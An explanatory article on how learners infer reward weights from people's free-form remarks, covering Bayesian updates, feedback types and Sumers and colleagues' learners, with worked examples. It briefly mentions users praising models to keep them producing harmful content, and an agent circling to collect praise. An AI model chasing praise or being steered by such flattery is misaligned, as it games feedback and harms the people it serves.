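# Learning Reward Weights from Free-Form Language Feedback

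## What does it mean to treat a remark as evidence about reward weights?

Learning reward weights from language feedback is a way to teach a robot or software agent what a person prefers, using the person's ordinary remarks. Someone watches the machine work and says "stay farther from the laptop", "good job" or "that was too slow". A program called the learner treats the remark as evidence of the person's reward weights, which are how much they care about certain measurable properties of the machine's behaviour. It then revises its estimates and uses them to plan the next run. The method belongs to reward learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a person's goals from what the person does or says. Researchers infer goals because those that engineers write by hand as a formula often produce the wrong behaviour. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues,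 2020) presents a general form of the language version, in which the person may phrase feedback in any way and the learner estimates the preferences behind it.

### Features, weights and two routes past a laptop

Suppose a robot carries coffee across a study, and an open laptop sits on a desk along the way. A trajectory, written τ, is the full sequence of states and actions in one run of the robot. A feature is a measurable property of behaviour, such as speed, time taken or distance to the laptop. Each feature has a weight, a number that says how much the person values more of it (if positive) or dislikes more of it (if negative). The reward function is the rule that scores a trajectory, and most work in this field uses a weighted sum:

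R(τ) = w·Φ(τ) = w₁Φ₁(τ) + w₂Φ₂(τ) + …

Here Φ(τ) is the list of feature totals for the run and w is the list of weights. The robot plans by looking for the trajectory with the highest R. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a system for simulated driving and robot arms, gets each total by adding up the feature's value at every time step. A total can also be a single measurement of the whole run, as in the coffee example, which uses the closest the cup comes to the laptop and the length of the trip in seconds.

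Route A passes 0.1 m from the laptop and takes 5 s. Route B passes 0.5 m away and takes 8 s. Let the reward be w_d × distance − w_t × time, with w_t fixed at 1.

| Route | Distance | Time | Reward if w_d = 5 | Reward if w_d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 m | 5 s | 0.5 − 5 = −4.5 | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| B | 0.5 m | 8 s | 2.5 − 8 = −5.5 | 5 − 8 = −3 |

At w_d = 5 the robot takes A, and at w_d = 10 it takes B. The routes tie at w_d = 3 / 0.4 = 7.5, where the extra 0.4 m is worth exactly the extra 3 s. So the weight is the number of extra seconds a person would accept for one more metre of clearance, which is ten seconds at w_d = 10.

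Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend the weighted sum with arguments that go back to the first work on inferring rewards from behaviour: linear rewards keep the computation feasible, people can read them, and any nonlinearity can go into the features. For example, a reward proportional to distance makes a cup 5 m from the laptop ten times as good as a cup 0.5 m away, which nobody believes. Replacing "distance" with "seconds spent within 30 cm of the laptop" fixes this and keeps the sum linear. However, this approach relies heavily on whoever writes the feature list.

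### Why only the ratio matters

If we double both weights, to w_d = 20 and w_t = 2, route A scores −8 and route B scores −6. The gap has doubled, but B still wins. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) contains a short proof that multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the highest score highest. So w_d = 10 is only meaningful relative to w_t.

Shi and Knox therefore treat the weights as a direction, a point on a sphere of radius one, so n features leave only n − 1 numbers to learn. In the coffee example, the only number to learn is the ratio of w_d to w_t. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also fix the length of the weight vector at one, which also rules out the trivial solution in which every weight is zero and every route ties.

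### Why one demonstration fits many weights

Before researchers turned to language, they mostly inferred weights from demonstrations, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose the person carries the cup along route B. If the person chose well, the robot learns only that w_d is at least 7.5 times w_t. Ratios of 8, 20 and 500 are all consistent with the demonstration.

Whether that matters depends on what the robot does next. If the desk is moved so that the long way round passes only 0.35 m from the laptop, and everything else stays the same, the switching point rises to 3 / 0.25 = 12. A robot that settled on a ratio of 8 now takes the short route past the laptop, while one that settled on 20 goes round, although both chose the same route in the old room. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues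 (2022) make the general point that several reward functions can fit even infinite data, and that this does no harm as long as they all lead to the same behaviour in the intended use.

Lee and colleagues give an example of how a further demonstration narrows the estimate of the reward weights. A delivery robot takes a two-step detour around a patch of mud. A person watching can conclude that the robot treats mud as at least as bad as two extra steps, but has no upper limit, and might well expect a four-step detour in a layout with two patches. The robot in fact treats mud as only as bad as three extra steps, so it drives straight through. Seeing this gives the watcher an upper limit.

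The coffee robot's difficulty is usually worse, because there are more than two features. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, study a robot arm that delivers a mug in a scene with a table, a laptop and a person. A curved path round the laptop could mean "avoid the laptop", "stay near the human", both, or "move in curves". Each simulated user likes, dislikes or ignores each of five features, which gives 242 distinct preferences. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy, meaning that the observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

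Words help here because they can name what matters. "Mind the laptop" rules out the curve hypothesis. But words can also be ambiguous. Hwang and colleagues point out that a bare "Stay away" could refer to the laptop, the table or the person, and that the movement may then resolve the ambiguity.

### Bayes' rule

A remark seldom pins the weights down, so the learner needs a way to shift its opinion by the right amount. Bayes' rule is the standard one. The learner starts with a prior, which is how probable it considers each set of weights before the remark. It then asks how probable this particular remark would be from a person who had those weights; that is the likelihood. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one gives the posterior, the learner's opinion afterwards:

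P(w | u, τ) ∝ P(u | w, τ) × P(w)

where u is the utterance and τ is the run that the person has just watched. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next remark.

Take the smallest possible case. The learner considers two values, w_d = 5 and w_d = 10, equally probable, with w_t = 1. The robot takes route A, and the person says "you should have gone the long way round", which picks out route B. For the likelihood, use the model of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, in which a person chooses among options and the probability of each option rises exponentially with its reward:

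P(B) = exp(β R(B)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))]

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 1, if w_d = 10, route B leads by one point and the person asks for it with probability 0.73. If w_d = 5, route B trails by one point and the probability is 0.27. After the remark, the posterior puts 73% on w_d = 10. Because the reward is linear, the robot can plan with the average weight. That average has risen from 7.5, where the routes tie exactly, to about 8.7, so the robot takes B. The same remark after another run would raise the probability that w_d = 10 to 88%, provided it is new evidence. Immediate repetitions of a remark do not count as separate observations.

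The scale of the weights matters again here. With w_d = 20 and w_t = 2, the gap between the routes is two points and the probability that the person asks for B is 0.88. Doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so under this model we cannot distinguish a person who cares a lot from one who chooses carefully.

The prior is seldom controversial. Sumers and colleagues, whose teachers and learners played a game with objects worth between −10 and 10 points, used a bell curve centred on zero, wide enough that about 95% of it fell in that range. The likelihood is harder to specify, and much of the difference between methods in this field comes from how they handle it. It requires, for example, the probability that a person with w_d = 10 says "hey, careful with that" and not "watch it". Abi Nader and colleagues consider it infeasible to model this directly, so they have a language model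 estimate the change in weights that the words convey, and treat the estimate as a noisy measurement of what the person wants. Sumers and colleagues reduce each remark to a sentiment score and the set of features it applies to. Jeon and colleagues treat the sentence as a choice from the set of sentences the person could have used.

### Four kinds of remark

As Jeon and colleagues put it, rewards belong to trajectories, so it makes no sense to ask for the reward of "Do not go over the water" until we connect those words to what the robot might do. This step, called grounding, means working out which feature, action or trajectory an utterance refers to. How this is done depends on the kind of remark.

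An evaluation praises or criticises what the learner did, as when the robot sets the cup down and the person says "good job". An instruction, which Sumers and colleagues call imperative feedback, names an action to take or one the learner should have taken, such as "go round the back of the desk". A description says which features are good or bad, such as "I don't like hot drinks near my laptop". A comparative correction asks for more or less of something than the last trajectory had, such as "farther from the laptop" or "that was too slow".

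Suppose the robot has just taken route A. The remarks send the learner to different places:

| Remark | What the learner must look up | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| "Good job" | The run it has just finished | 0.1 m and 5 s |
| "Go round the back of the desk" | The route on its map that fits the words | 0.5 m and 8 s |
| "I don't like hot drinks near my laptop" | The feature that the words name | Distance, with no route attached |
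| "Farther from the laptop" | The named feature and the run to compare with | Distance, above 0.1 m |

A learner that grounds a remark in the wrong features can learn the opposite of what the person meant. Suppose the robot takes route A and the person remarks, "keeping well clear of the laptop is good". Treating this as a description raises w_d, but treating it as praise for the last run credits route A, which took the cup 10 cm from the keyboard. Sumers and colleagues therefore classify each utterance and use its type to choose the target features.

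Even with the right row, the learner still has to work out what the remark implies about the weights. "Good job" applies to everything in the run at once, so the learner cannot tell whether the person liked the speed or did not mind the distance. To use an instruction that mentions the back of the desk, the learner needs a map good enough to find it. It can use a description without a run, as long as it has a feature that matches the words. A comparative correction gives a direction but not an amount, so it yields an inequality on the weights. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, ground "move farther from the stove" by constructing an imaginary trajectory, like the one the robot just ran but farther from the stove, and recording that the person prefers it.

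These terms vary across the literature. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses "comparative" for a choice between two recorded stretches of behaviour, and counts demonstrations and corrected trajectories as instructional. Its descriptions are close to the sense above, since each attaches a value to a set of features rather than to a single run. But all its feedback is simulated and takes the form of numbers, rankings and trajectories, so the problem of working out what a sentence refers to doesn't arise.

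### Obeying, learning a weight, changing the list

The robot holds w_d = 5 and w_t = 1, sets off along route A and hears "stay farther from the laptop". It can obey by swinging wide for the rest of this trip without changing its weights, but then it will take route A again tomorrow. Robots long treated a push in much the same way. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) write in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that robots traditionally handled physical contact as a disturbance and went back to their original behaviour once it ended. They argue that the push is information about how the robot should do its task.

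The same argument applies to speech, and the robot retains what it learns from a remark. If the remark raises w_d above 7.5, the robot will take route B tomorrow without being asked, and it will weigh clearance against time differently in rooms it has never seen. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a shift from agents that obey language to agents that learn from it. Sometimes a remark calls only for obedience. "Wait there a second" is poor evidence about anyone's lasting preferences, and a learner that turns every passing request into a permanent weight will also make mistakes.

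Both responses depend on distance to the laptop being one of the robot's features. Suppose its only feature is time. The reward is then −w_t × time, and route A scores higher for every positive w_t. There is no weight on laptop distance for the remark to raise. A learner that can adjust only weights can make route B score higher only by turning w_t negative, which would imply that the person prefers to wait longer for coffee. The learner needs a new feature for distance to the laptop.

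*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) is about this kind of change. On hearing "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the system adds the laptop to its features as an obstacle, broadens that feature to cover all electronics, and drops a feature about a bowl that no longer matters. It also uses Bayes' rule, but to infer the feature list Φ from the remark rather than the weights w, which the robot then learns from demonstrations.

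## How do people phrase feedback when they teach an agent?

Many systems that learn from people fix the form of the feedback in advance, such as plus and minus buttons or a short list of commands, which hides what people would otherwise have said. To collect their corpus, Sumers and colleagues let the teacher type anything into a chat box while a second person controlled the robot.

### A game in which one player knows the values

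The experiment used 208 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs, and put them in 104 pairs. The learner in each pair steered a robot round a screen holding 20 coloured shapes, five in each corner. Only the teacher could see how many points each object was worth. Colour determined whether an object was worth having and shape determined how many points were at stake, so for one teacher the pink squares were worth 8 to 10 points and the pink triangles 1 to 3. The learner had eight seconds, enough to reach one corner, and then the teacher could write feedback with no time limit. Each pair played ten episodes, with new objects each time. Each player earned $1.50 and a bonus of up to a dollar that rose with the learner's score.

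That makes 1,040 episodes. Sumers and colleagues also report 1,040 messages, so they seem to count everything a teacher wrote after one run as a single message, although teachers often sent several. Of the episodes, 63% contained evaluation ("Keep it up excellent"), 34% contained description ("The light-blue squares are high valued") and 6% contained instruction ("Top left would have been better"). The shares add up to more than 100% because some episodes count under two headings, such as when a teacher praised the last run and also explained the colours.

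These figures are less certain than they look, because they come from a classifier that Sumers and colleagues trained on 685 hand-labelled remarks from pilot runs. It scored 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect. By their definition, it puts every remark into one of the three kinds. It has no category for irrelevant messages, which some teachers did send, so those must have been counted as one of the three. Comparative corrections have no category either, but the game gave teachers little reason to make them, since an object either is a pink square or isn't.

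Sumers and colleagues think instructions were rare because describing good objects is easier than spelling out the best run. A learner could pick any corner and any combination of the five objects in it, which gives 124 possible runs. Naming the best one might mean saying "top left, take both pink squares and the pink circle, leave the yellow triangle". That instruction would be out of date once the objects changed in the next episode, while "pink squares are best" held for all ten episodes. In practice, the instructions named a whole corner without specifying objects. The coffee robot, by contrast, has two routes past the laptop, and "go round the back of the desk" is quick to say and just as useful the next day. Instructions would probably make up more than 6% of feedback in that setting.

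### Teachers adjust to the learner

Teachers mostly used description at the start of the game and moved to evaluation as their learners' scores rose. Sumers and colleagues call this pattern scaffolding, a term from education research, which is also where they found the three kinds of feedback. They report that this research generally finds description the most effective for human students.

Level 6 is evidence that teachers don't drift towards "good job" only because they are tired of typing. Every pair played the same ten levels with the same values in the same places. When learners did badly on the sixth, teachers went back to descriptive feedback.

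People talking aloud do something similar. Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues (2009), in *How people talk when teaching a robot*, recorded people speaking unscripted, one at a time, to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down. People used their voices differently depending on how well the dinosaur had been doing. They also used intensely emotional tones without being asked, and spoke without waiting for the dinosaur to finish an action.

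The early remarks are hard to fit into the mathematics. In Bayes' rule as set out for the coffee robot, τ is the run that the person has just watched. If the person says "no, no" while the cup is still a metre from the laptop, the run is only half over, and they may be objecting to where the robot seems to be heading. This problem did not show up in the chat game, because teachers wrote their feedback only after the eight seconds were up. A transcript of the dinosaur sessions would also lose the tone of voice, which may have been much of the message.

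### What people do with a reward slider

People who can give only praise and criticism still try to say other things. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. The players could only drag a bar with the mouse to send a score between −1 and 1, either in general or attached to an object. The instructions stated that these scores were feedback and that players could not tell Sophie what to do.

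Many of them tried to give instructions anyway. Thomaz and colleagues looked at moments when Sophie stood facing the shelf and the bowl or the tray sat on it, empty. Sophie had not yet done anything with the empty object that deserved a reward, so a positive score on it can only mean "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 players sent such scores. For eight players, fewer than half of the object scores concerned the object Sophie had last used. The learning algorithm treated every score as a rating of the whole situation, and many players stopped sending object scores when they noticed that these changed nothing. Instructions were thus common in this game, where they were short and useful, even though the rules forbade them, but rare in the game where they were long and came late.

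The scores also leaned positive, with an average of 69.8% above zero. Most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so Sophie's improvement doesn't explain this. Thomaz and colleagues offer two other explanations. Players may have wanted to encourage Sophie, and several said in interviews that they thought praise worked better. Or they may have given up on criticism because Sophie showed no reaction to it. The first explanation has some later support, since people used the evaluation channel less for encouragement when Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate button for it. The pair continued the research in *Teachable robots* (2008), and an agent designed around such habits learned more quickly, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Sophie’s Kitchen* page. *The carrot and the stick* (Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter, 2008) found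 a similar tilt, with people praising a robot more than they praised a human partner but punishing both about equally.

A person who rewards a learner may be giving it something it will want more of, or telling it that what it did was right. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, found a way to tell these apart. They asked 40 people, and used the data of 39, to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping in the garden. The map had nine tiles, and each person saw all 24 possible single moves, each by a different dog. After each move, they set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats.

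Suppose a trainer gives a dog +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one. The dog can go up, up and right along the path (+3), step down twice through the garden (−2) and step left out of it, back to where it started (+1). Each lap earns +2, so a dog that wants treats should circle forever and never reach the house. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle. Someone using treats as incentives should avoid creating one, but 36 of the 39 people created at least one, even judged by their own opinions of which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would like. The six-move lap earned 1.20 on average. Another 80 people then did the task, and cycles appeared for 36 of the 40 who gave only physical rewards and punishments and 35 of the 40 who gave only spoken ones. Further experiments, with a dog that improved and with real learning algorithms, showed the same bias towards using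 feedback to communicate rather than as an incentive.

This favors treating a remark as evidence about the weights rather than as a reward to collect. If the coffee robot were collecting praise, it could go back and forth past the desk, keeping its distance each time to hear "good" again. When it treats the word as evidence, it learns something about distance and brings the coffee.

But people do not all mean the same thing by a reward. Fifteen of the 39 used rewards to mark the correct move. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction. Most of these 16 had said beforehand that the dog should end up in the house, so they had understood the task. For them, "good" meant something like "you're allowed there". The same ambiguity arises when a coffee robot passes the laptop at half a metre and hears "good", because that distance may be ideal or merely acceptable.

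Ho and colleagues found that people gave rewards and punishments in almost equal measure. This need not contradict the results from Sophie's kitchen, because the dog trainers had to judge every move, including all the wrong ones, while Sophie's trainers chose when to send a score. Much of the bias towards praise may come from when people choose to respond.

### Chats, code and newer robots

In all of these studies the participants were there to teach. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked at people who wanted something for themselves. They went through the first 300 multi-turn conversations in a public collection of chats with language models, and kept 223 after removing those that were offensive or not in English. They found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 conversations:

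| What the user did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for something missing from the answer | 24 |
| Pointed out a mistake and said how to fix it | 18 |
| Pointed out a mistake and nothing more | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | 9 |

So the bias towards praise reverses here. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this is unsurprising, since correcting a model helps users get what they want and thanking it is less practical. The teachers in both games earned more when their learners did well, so encouragement might have earned them more. The share of instructions also looks very different. In the 37 repeated requests and the 18 explained corrections, users mostly tell the model what it should have produced, much as they would in an instruction.

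Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations and also found praise rare and complaints common, especially later in a conversation. In the chats closest to everyday use, 85 of the 86 turns from the fifth onwards contained feedback. In one of the two collections, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get a model to do something harmful, and users praised the model to keep it going. Like Sophie's trainers, they were trying to influence the next step, so a learner that treated their praise as approval of the previous step would learn the wrong thing.

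Programmers who use coding agents, which are language models that edit and run software, also have their own goals. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions, their objections include corrections, rejections and reports that something still doesn't work. One person asked for a change to a README file, stopped the agent when it started on installation commands, and repeated the original request word for word. The dinosaur's teachers in 2009 also gave feedback before the robot had finished, so that habit seems to have lasted. The repeated request is strong evidence that the agent misunderstood, but it is harder to use because it adds no new information about what the person wanted.

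Some objections contain no words. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which is about simulating such users, counts it as a rejection when a person refuses to let the agent run a command. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), people who were unhappy with a robot's revised plan could restore the old one and try another request.

Recent robot studies include less about wording because they usually focus on whether the system worked. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system by acting out an activity and talking through it, then corrected it in the same way. Eighteen found correcting it easy. But 16 had time for only one round of feedback, which is too little to tell whether people move from explanation to praise as the learner improves.

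### "Nice and quick, but the laptop, come on"

Suppose the coffee robot takes the short route, 10 cm from the laptop, and the person says, "Nice and quick, but the laptop, come on, do you have to?" This is ordinary feedback, but nearly every part of it is hard for the robot to interpret.

The message contains several kinds of feedback. "Nice and quick" praises the trip time, and the rest is a complaint. How often this happens depends on how one counts. Liu and colleagues found more than one kind in only 5 of 443 turns, such as a "good answer" followed by a request to continue from step 17. Teachers in the object game had just watched a whole run and could send several messages about it, so they had more feedback to mix. Sumers and colleagues split messages at punctuation marks before interpreting them, which would separate the praise from the complaint here, but speech has no punctuation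 to split at.

"The laptop" is a bare noun phrase that names a thing without judging it. Teachers in the object game often wrote "top left" or "pink circles" to mean that these were good, so Sumers and colleagues had one of their learners treat any phrase with no detectable sentiment as positive. In the coffee example, the effect of this rule would depend on the choice of feature. If the feature is distance from the laptop, a positive reading raises w_d and the robot moves away, which is right by luck. If the feature is seconds spent within 30 cm of the laptop, the same reading teaches the robot to linger there.

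Feedback such as "Come on" expresses frustration. Some teachers in the object game grew frustrated because their learners ignored them, and Sumers and colleagues kept those messages in. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed offensive conversations, so their counts probably understate the anger in ordinary use. Strong language is not always a sign of a large weight. Someone who asks mildly on Monday and shouts on Thursday may care no more than before, and be angry only because nothing changed in between.

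People also phrase feedback as questions. "Do you have to?" is a request to stop, although a literal answer would be "no". Liu and colleagues describe a user who asks whether the model could label the y-axis of a plot, which implies that the first plot fell short. *SWE-WhatIf* uses a language model to sort users' messages and reminds it that a question can push back. People find the sorting hard too. In Liu and colleagues' study, two of the researchers labelled the same chats with six categories, and their agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

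A remark can also be false. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) proposes that an agent in a simulated environment should treat a correction as a hypothesis until the agent has checked it against its observations. This works for factual claims such as "the laptop isn't on the desk any more", but not for preferences such as "I don't want coffee near my laptop", where the speaker is the authority. A learner therefore needs to distinguish the two before it changes any weights.

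### Assigned preferences and people's own

Teachers in the object game cared about pink squares because they were paid to. Robot studies often assign preferences too. For *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, participants received $25 for an hour, made two practice corrections and then typed corrections until the robot's behaviour matched a preference that the researchers had chosen, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. This is useful because researchers must know the right answer to measure whether the robot has learned it, and chat logs seldom include that answer.

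People with preferences of their own probably phrase their remarks in much the same way. Paid teachers and ordinary users both leave remarks incomplete, mix praise with requests and fail to make clear what they are referring to. But praise made up 69.8% of the scores in Sophie's kitchen and only 9% of the feedback in the chats, so a learner that assumed the proportions from one setting would start out badly wrong in the other.

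Paid teachers also have no task other than teaching, unlike ordinary users. *Feedback by Design* (2026), an interview study of people who use chatbots, found that their feedback tended to be reactive, short-lived and about the latest answer, rather than goal-directed and specific as education research recommends. Inexperienced users often gave up, and one hadn't known that feedback was possible. Some experienced users instead wrote a very detailed first request, so they stated their preferences before there was any behaviour to comment on. A learner that waits for corrections would miss the preferences of both groups.

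Vocabulary also differs. The colours and shapes in the object game were easy to name, and a list of synonyms such as "pink", "magenta" and "violet" was enough to recognise them. Someone who dislikes the way a robot moves round their desk may have no word for it. People at home also have no table of values to read from. They may not know how many extra seconds a metre of clearance is worth until the cup goes past the keyboard, and they could well answer differently next week.

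Assigned preferences also limit what participants can complain about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), where people gave demonstrations instead of remarks, the researchers told participants all four objectives at the start and again before each condition: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from the laptop and away from people. Participants therefore had no reason to object to anything else, such as the noise of the arm.

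## How do praise and criticism become evidence about particular features?

"Good job" names no feature and gives no number. To learn reward weights from it, a program has to work out how pleased the person is, and with what. Sumers and colleagues treat these as two separate quantities. The sentiment, ζ (zeta), is a number for how positive or negative the remark is. The target features, f, are a list with one entry per feature, showing how far the remark concerns each one. One equation ties both to the weights:

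ζ ~ N(f·w, σ²)

The sentiment of a remark should equal the combined weight of the features it is about, plus random error with variance σ². A learner that has the sentiment ζ and the features f can therefore estimate the weights w. The practice of separating a sentiment from its target comes from software that mines product reviews, where a single star rating can't show that a buyer loved a camera's lens and hated its battery.

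### Scoring the remark and choosing its target

The learner splits a message at its punctuation marks, classifies each piece, and then scores the sentiment. Sumers and colleagues used VADER, a sentiment scorer made for social media posts, which combines ratings from a list of words into a number between −1 and 1. They multiplied that number by 30, which worked best of the values they tried. After scaling, "Keep it up excellent" scored +17 and "Not a good move" scored −10.

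The kind of remark then determines f:

| Kind of remark | Target features f | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Feature totals of the run just finished, Φ(τ) | "Not a good move": every object the learner collected |
| Instruction | Feature totals of the action named | "Top left would have been better": every object in that corner |
| Description | 1 for each feature named, 0 for the rest | "I think Yellow is bad": yellow |

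The learner also rescales f so that its entries add up to 1. Without this step, praise for a run of five objects would carry more weight than a description of one. As a side effect, the learner compares ζ with the average value of the objects in the run, not the total, so it interprets "good job" the same way after one excellent object as after five.

The last step is Bayesian linear regression, which is Bayes' rule for the case where both the prior and the error are bell curves. The learner keeps a mean for each weight and a table Σ, which records how unsure it is about each weight and how an error in one would go with an error in another. On hearing a remark, it computes

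K = Σf / (f·Σf + σ²)

new mean = old mean + K × (ζ − f·old mean)

new Σ = Σ − K(Σf)ᵀ

The bracket in the second line is the surprise, which is the observed sentiment minus the predicted sentiment. K divides this surprise among the features. Before the next run, the learner draws one set of weights at random from its posterior and chooses the run that scores highest under them, so it still tries options whose value is uncertain.

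### "Good job", then "B is bad"

Suppose a learner plays a game with two kinds of object, A and B. Following Sumers and colleagues, the learner starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25 for each weight, and the noise variance σ² is 0.5. It collects three As and one B, so f = (0.75, 0.25). The teacher then types "Good job", for which ζ = 17.

The learner predicted 0 and received 17. Σf is (18.75, 6.25) and f·Σf is 15.625, so K is (18.75, 6.25) / 16.125, or about (1.16, 0.39). Multiplying K by 17 gives mean weights of about (19.8, 6.6). A gets three times as much credit as B because there were three times as many As. B also gets some credit, although the teacher may only have tolerated it.

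Now the teacher adds "B is bad", with ζ = −16 and f = (0, 1). The learner predicted 6.6, so the surprise is −22.6. The new means are about (26.9, −15.5). The mean for B has fallen, as it should, but the mean for A has risen by 7 points even though the new feedback doesn't mention A.

Criticism of B raises the estimate of A's weight because the learner inferred from the earlier praise that 0.75 w_A + 0.25 w_B is about 17. If B lowers that sum, A must be better than the learner thought. The praise left a covariance of −7.3 between the two weights in Σ, so lowering the estimate of one raises the estimate of the other. The final weights still fit the praise reasonably well, since 0.75 × 26.9 − 0.25 × 15.5 is 16.3. The learner would have reached the same weights if it had heard "B is bad" first.

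Regression uses vague and precise remarks to correct each other, even when they are several runs apart. This is its main advantage over adding points to whatever the teacher seems to like.

Both weights lie outside the true range of −10 to 10 points per object because the method stretches sentiment to a scale of ±30. This does little harm. As with the coffee robot, only the ratio of the weights matters, so dividing both by three, to (9.0, −5.2), leaves every run ranked as before.

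Rescaling the weights can't fix a wrong ratio between them. Suppose one corner holds a single object worth 9 and another holds four objects worth 2 each, so the first corner is better by 9 points to 8. A learner with weights of 20 and 10 ranks the two kinds of object correctly, but it values the corners at 20 and 40 and goes to the wrong one.

### The literal, pragmatic and neural learners

Sumers and colleagues call the procedure so far the literal learner, since it uses only the explicit content of an utterance. It handles bare phrases badly. When a teacher types "pink circles", the word list gives the phrase a sentiment score of 0. The literal learner treats ζ = 0 as strong evidence that pink circles are worth nothing, rather than skipping the message. If the teacher then writes that pink circles are excellent, with ζ = 17, the weight rises to only 8.4. Without the first message it would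 have reached 16.7.

The pragmatic learner adds two rules, both loosely based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Grice held that speakers say no more than they need to, so the learner treats bare phrases as positive by default, setting ζ to 15 instead of 0. He also held that speakers say what is relevant, so the learner follows each update with a second one, at ζ = −30, on every feature that the first left out.

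That penalty suits the game, where a teacher limited to a few words would name the objects worth having. It would suit the coffee robot much less well. If someone says "quicker, please" without mentioning the laptop, the penalty would lower the weight on keeping clear of it. People may leave a feature out because it doesn't matter or because the robot is already getting it right.

The neural learner is a small network that takes in the words of the message and the feature totals of the run, and estimates the value of each of nine kinds of object. It has no rules about sentiment or target features. Sumers and colleagues trained it on 388 episodes from the games between people, after removing many high-scoring episodes so that it wouldn't learn to be optimistic by default. They also expanded the data 36-fold by swapping colours and shapes in both the words and the objects, so that the network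 could not memorise that pink was good. They compare this training to training a cleaning robot in the factory before it adapts to its owner.

The network averages the words of a message and ignores their order, so "pink good, yellow bad" and "yellow good, pink bad" produce the same average. Any difference in the network's output for these two messages must come from the run.

### Tests with new teachers

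Sumers and colleagues recruited 148 new people, who each taught one of the three learners for ten episodes. They also replayed the messages from the original games to each learner. In a separate test, they fed the learners remarks drawn at random from the whole corpus, or from one kind of feedback only, and measured how well they played 100 other levels. All scores are percentages of the highest possible score, and Sumers and colleagues report them as follows:

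| Learner | Live teacher | Replayed messages | All remarks, random order | Evaluations only | Descriptions only | Instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 | 40.5 | 38.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 58.2 | 31.7 |
| Neural | 35.0 | 25.3 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 53.2 | – |
| Human | 44.3 | – | – | – | – | – |

The pragmatic learner came within two points of the human learners with live teachers and beat the literal learner by an estimated 7.8 points (95% interval 2.7 to 12.9). The data did not show a clear difference between the neural and literal learners. Two crude rules about what people leave unsaid worked better than a network trained on hundreds of episodes, although a bigger network with more data might well have outperformed them.

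The comparison with people is rougher. Human learners saw their score and running bonus after every run, so they could learn something about the values even when the teacher's message was uninformative. But they had eight seconds to steer a robot with the arrow keys, while the programs only had to choose one of 124 runs. They also played in the earlier experiment, with teachers from a different recruitment site. So 42.8 against 44.3 is good evidence that the pragmatic learner was in the same range as people, but it doesn't reliably show which of them learned more from the words.

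Live teaching made no significant difference on average, but learners with live teachers pulled ahead of those given replayed messages as the episodes went on. This fits the idea that live teachers were responding to their learner's mistakes, since replayed messages were written about another learner's run.

Human students generally learn most from descriptions, so it is surprising that the literal learner did about as well on evaluations as on descriptions, and that the neural learner did slightly better on evaluations. A program that has the run's feature totals can learn quite a lot from "good job". Scores were lowest for instructions, probably because "top left would have been better" is treated as credit for everything in that corner, including the objects the teacher would have left behind. The pragmatic rules helped most with descriptions, where bare phrases like "pink circles" and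 informative omissions are common.

The neural network learned, without being told, to interpret praise according to what happened in the run and a phrase like "pink squares" independently of the run. But it did not learn to lower the weight on a feature after a remark like "yellow is bad", because teachers mostly described what was good and such remarks were rare in the training data. People are quite likely to give this kind of feedback just after watching a robot do something alarming.

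### Praise as a training signal

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced a much earlier and simpler method, TAMER, which uses praise without modeling the features of a person's preferences. A trainer watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval by pressing a button or saying "good" or "bad". The agent treats the signal as a label on what it did in the last moment or two. From these labels it fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how much praise the trainer would give for action a in situation s, and it always takes the action with the highest prediction. When the trainer is silent, the agent leaves Ĥ unchanged, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

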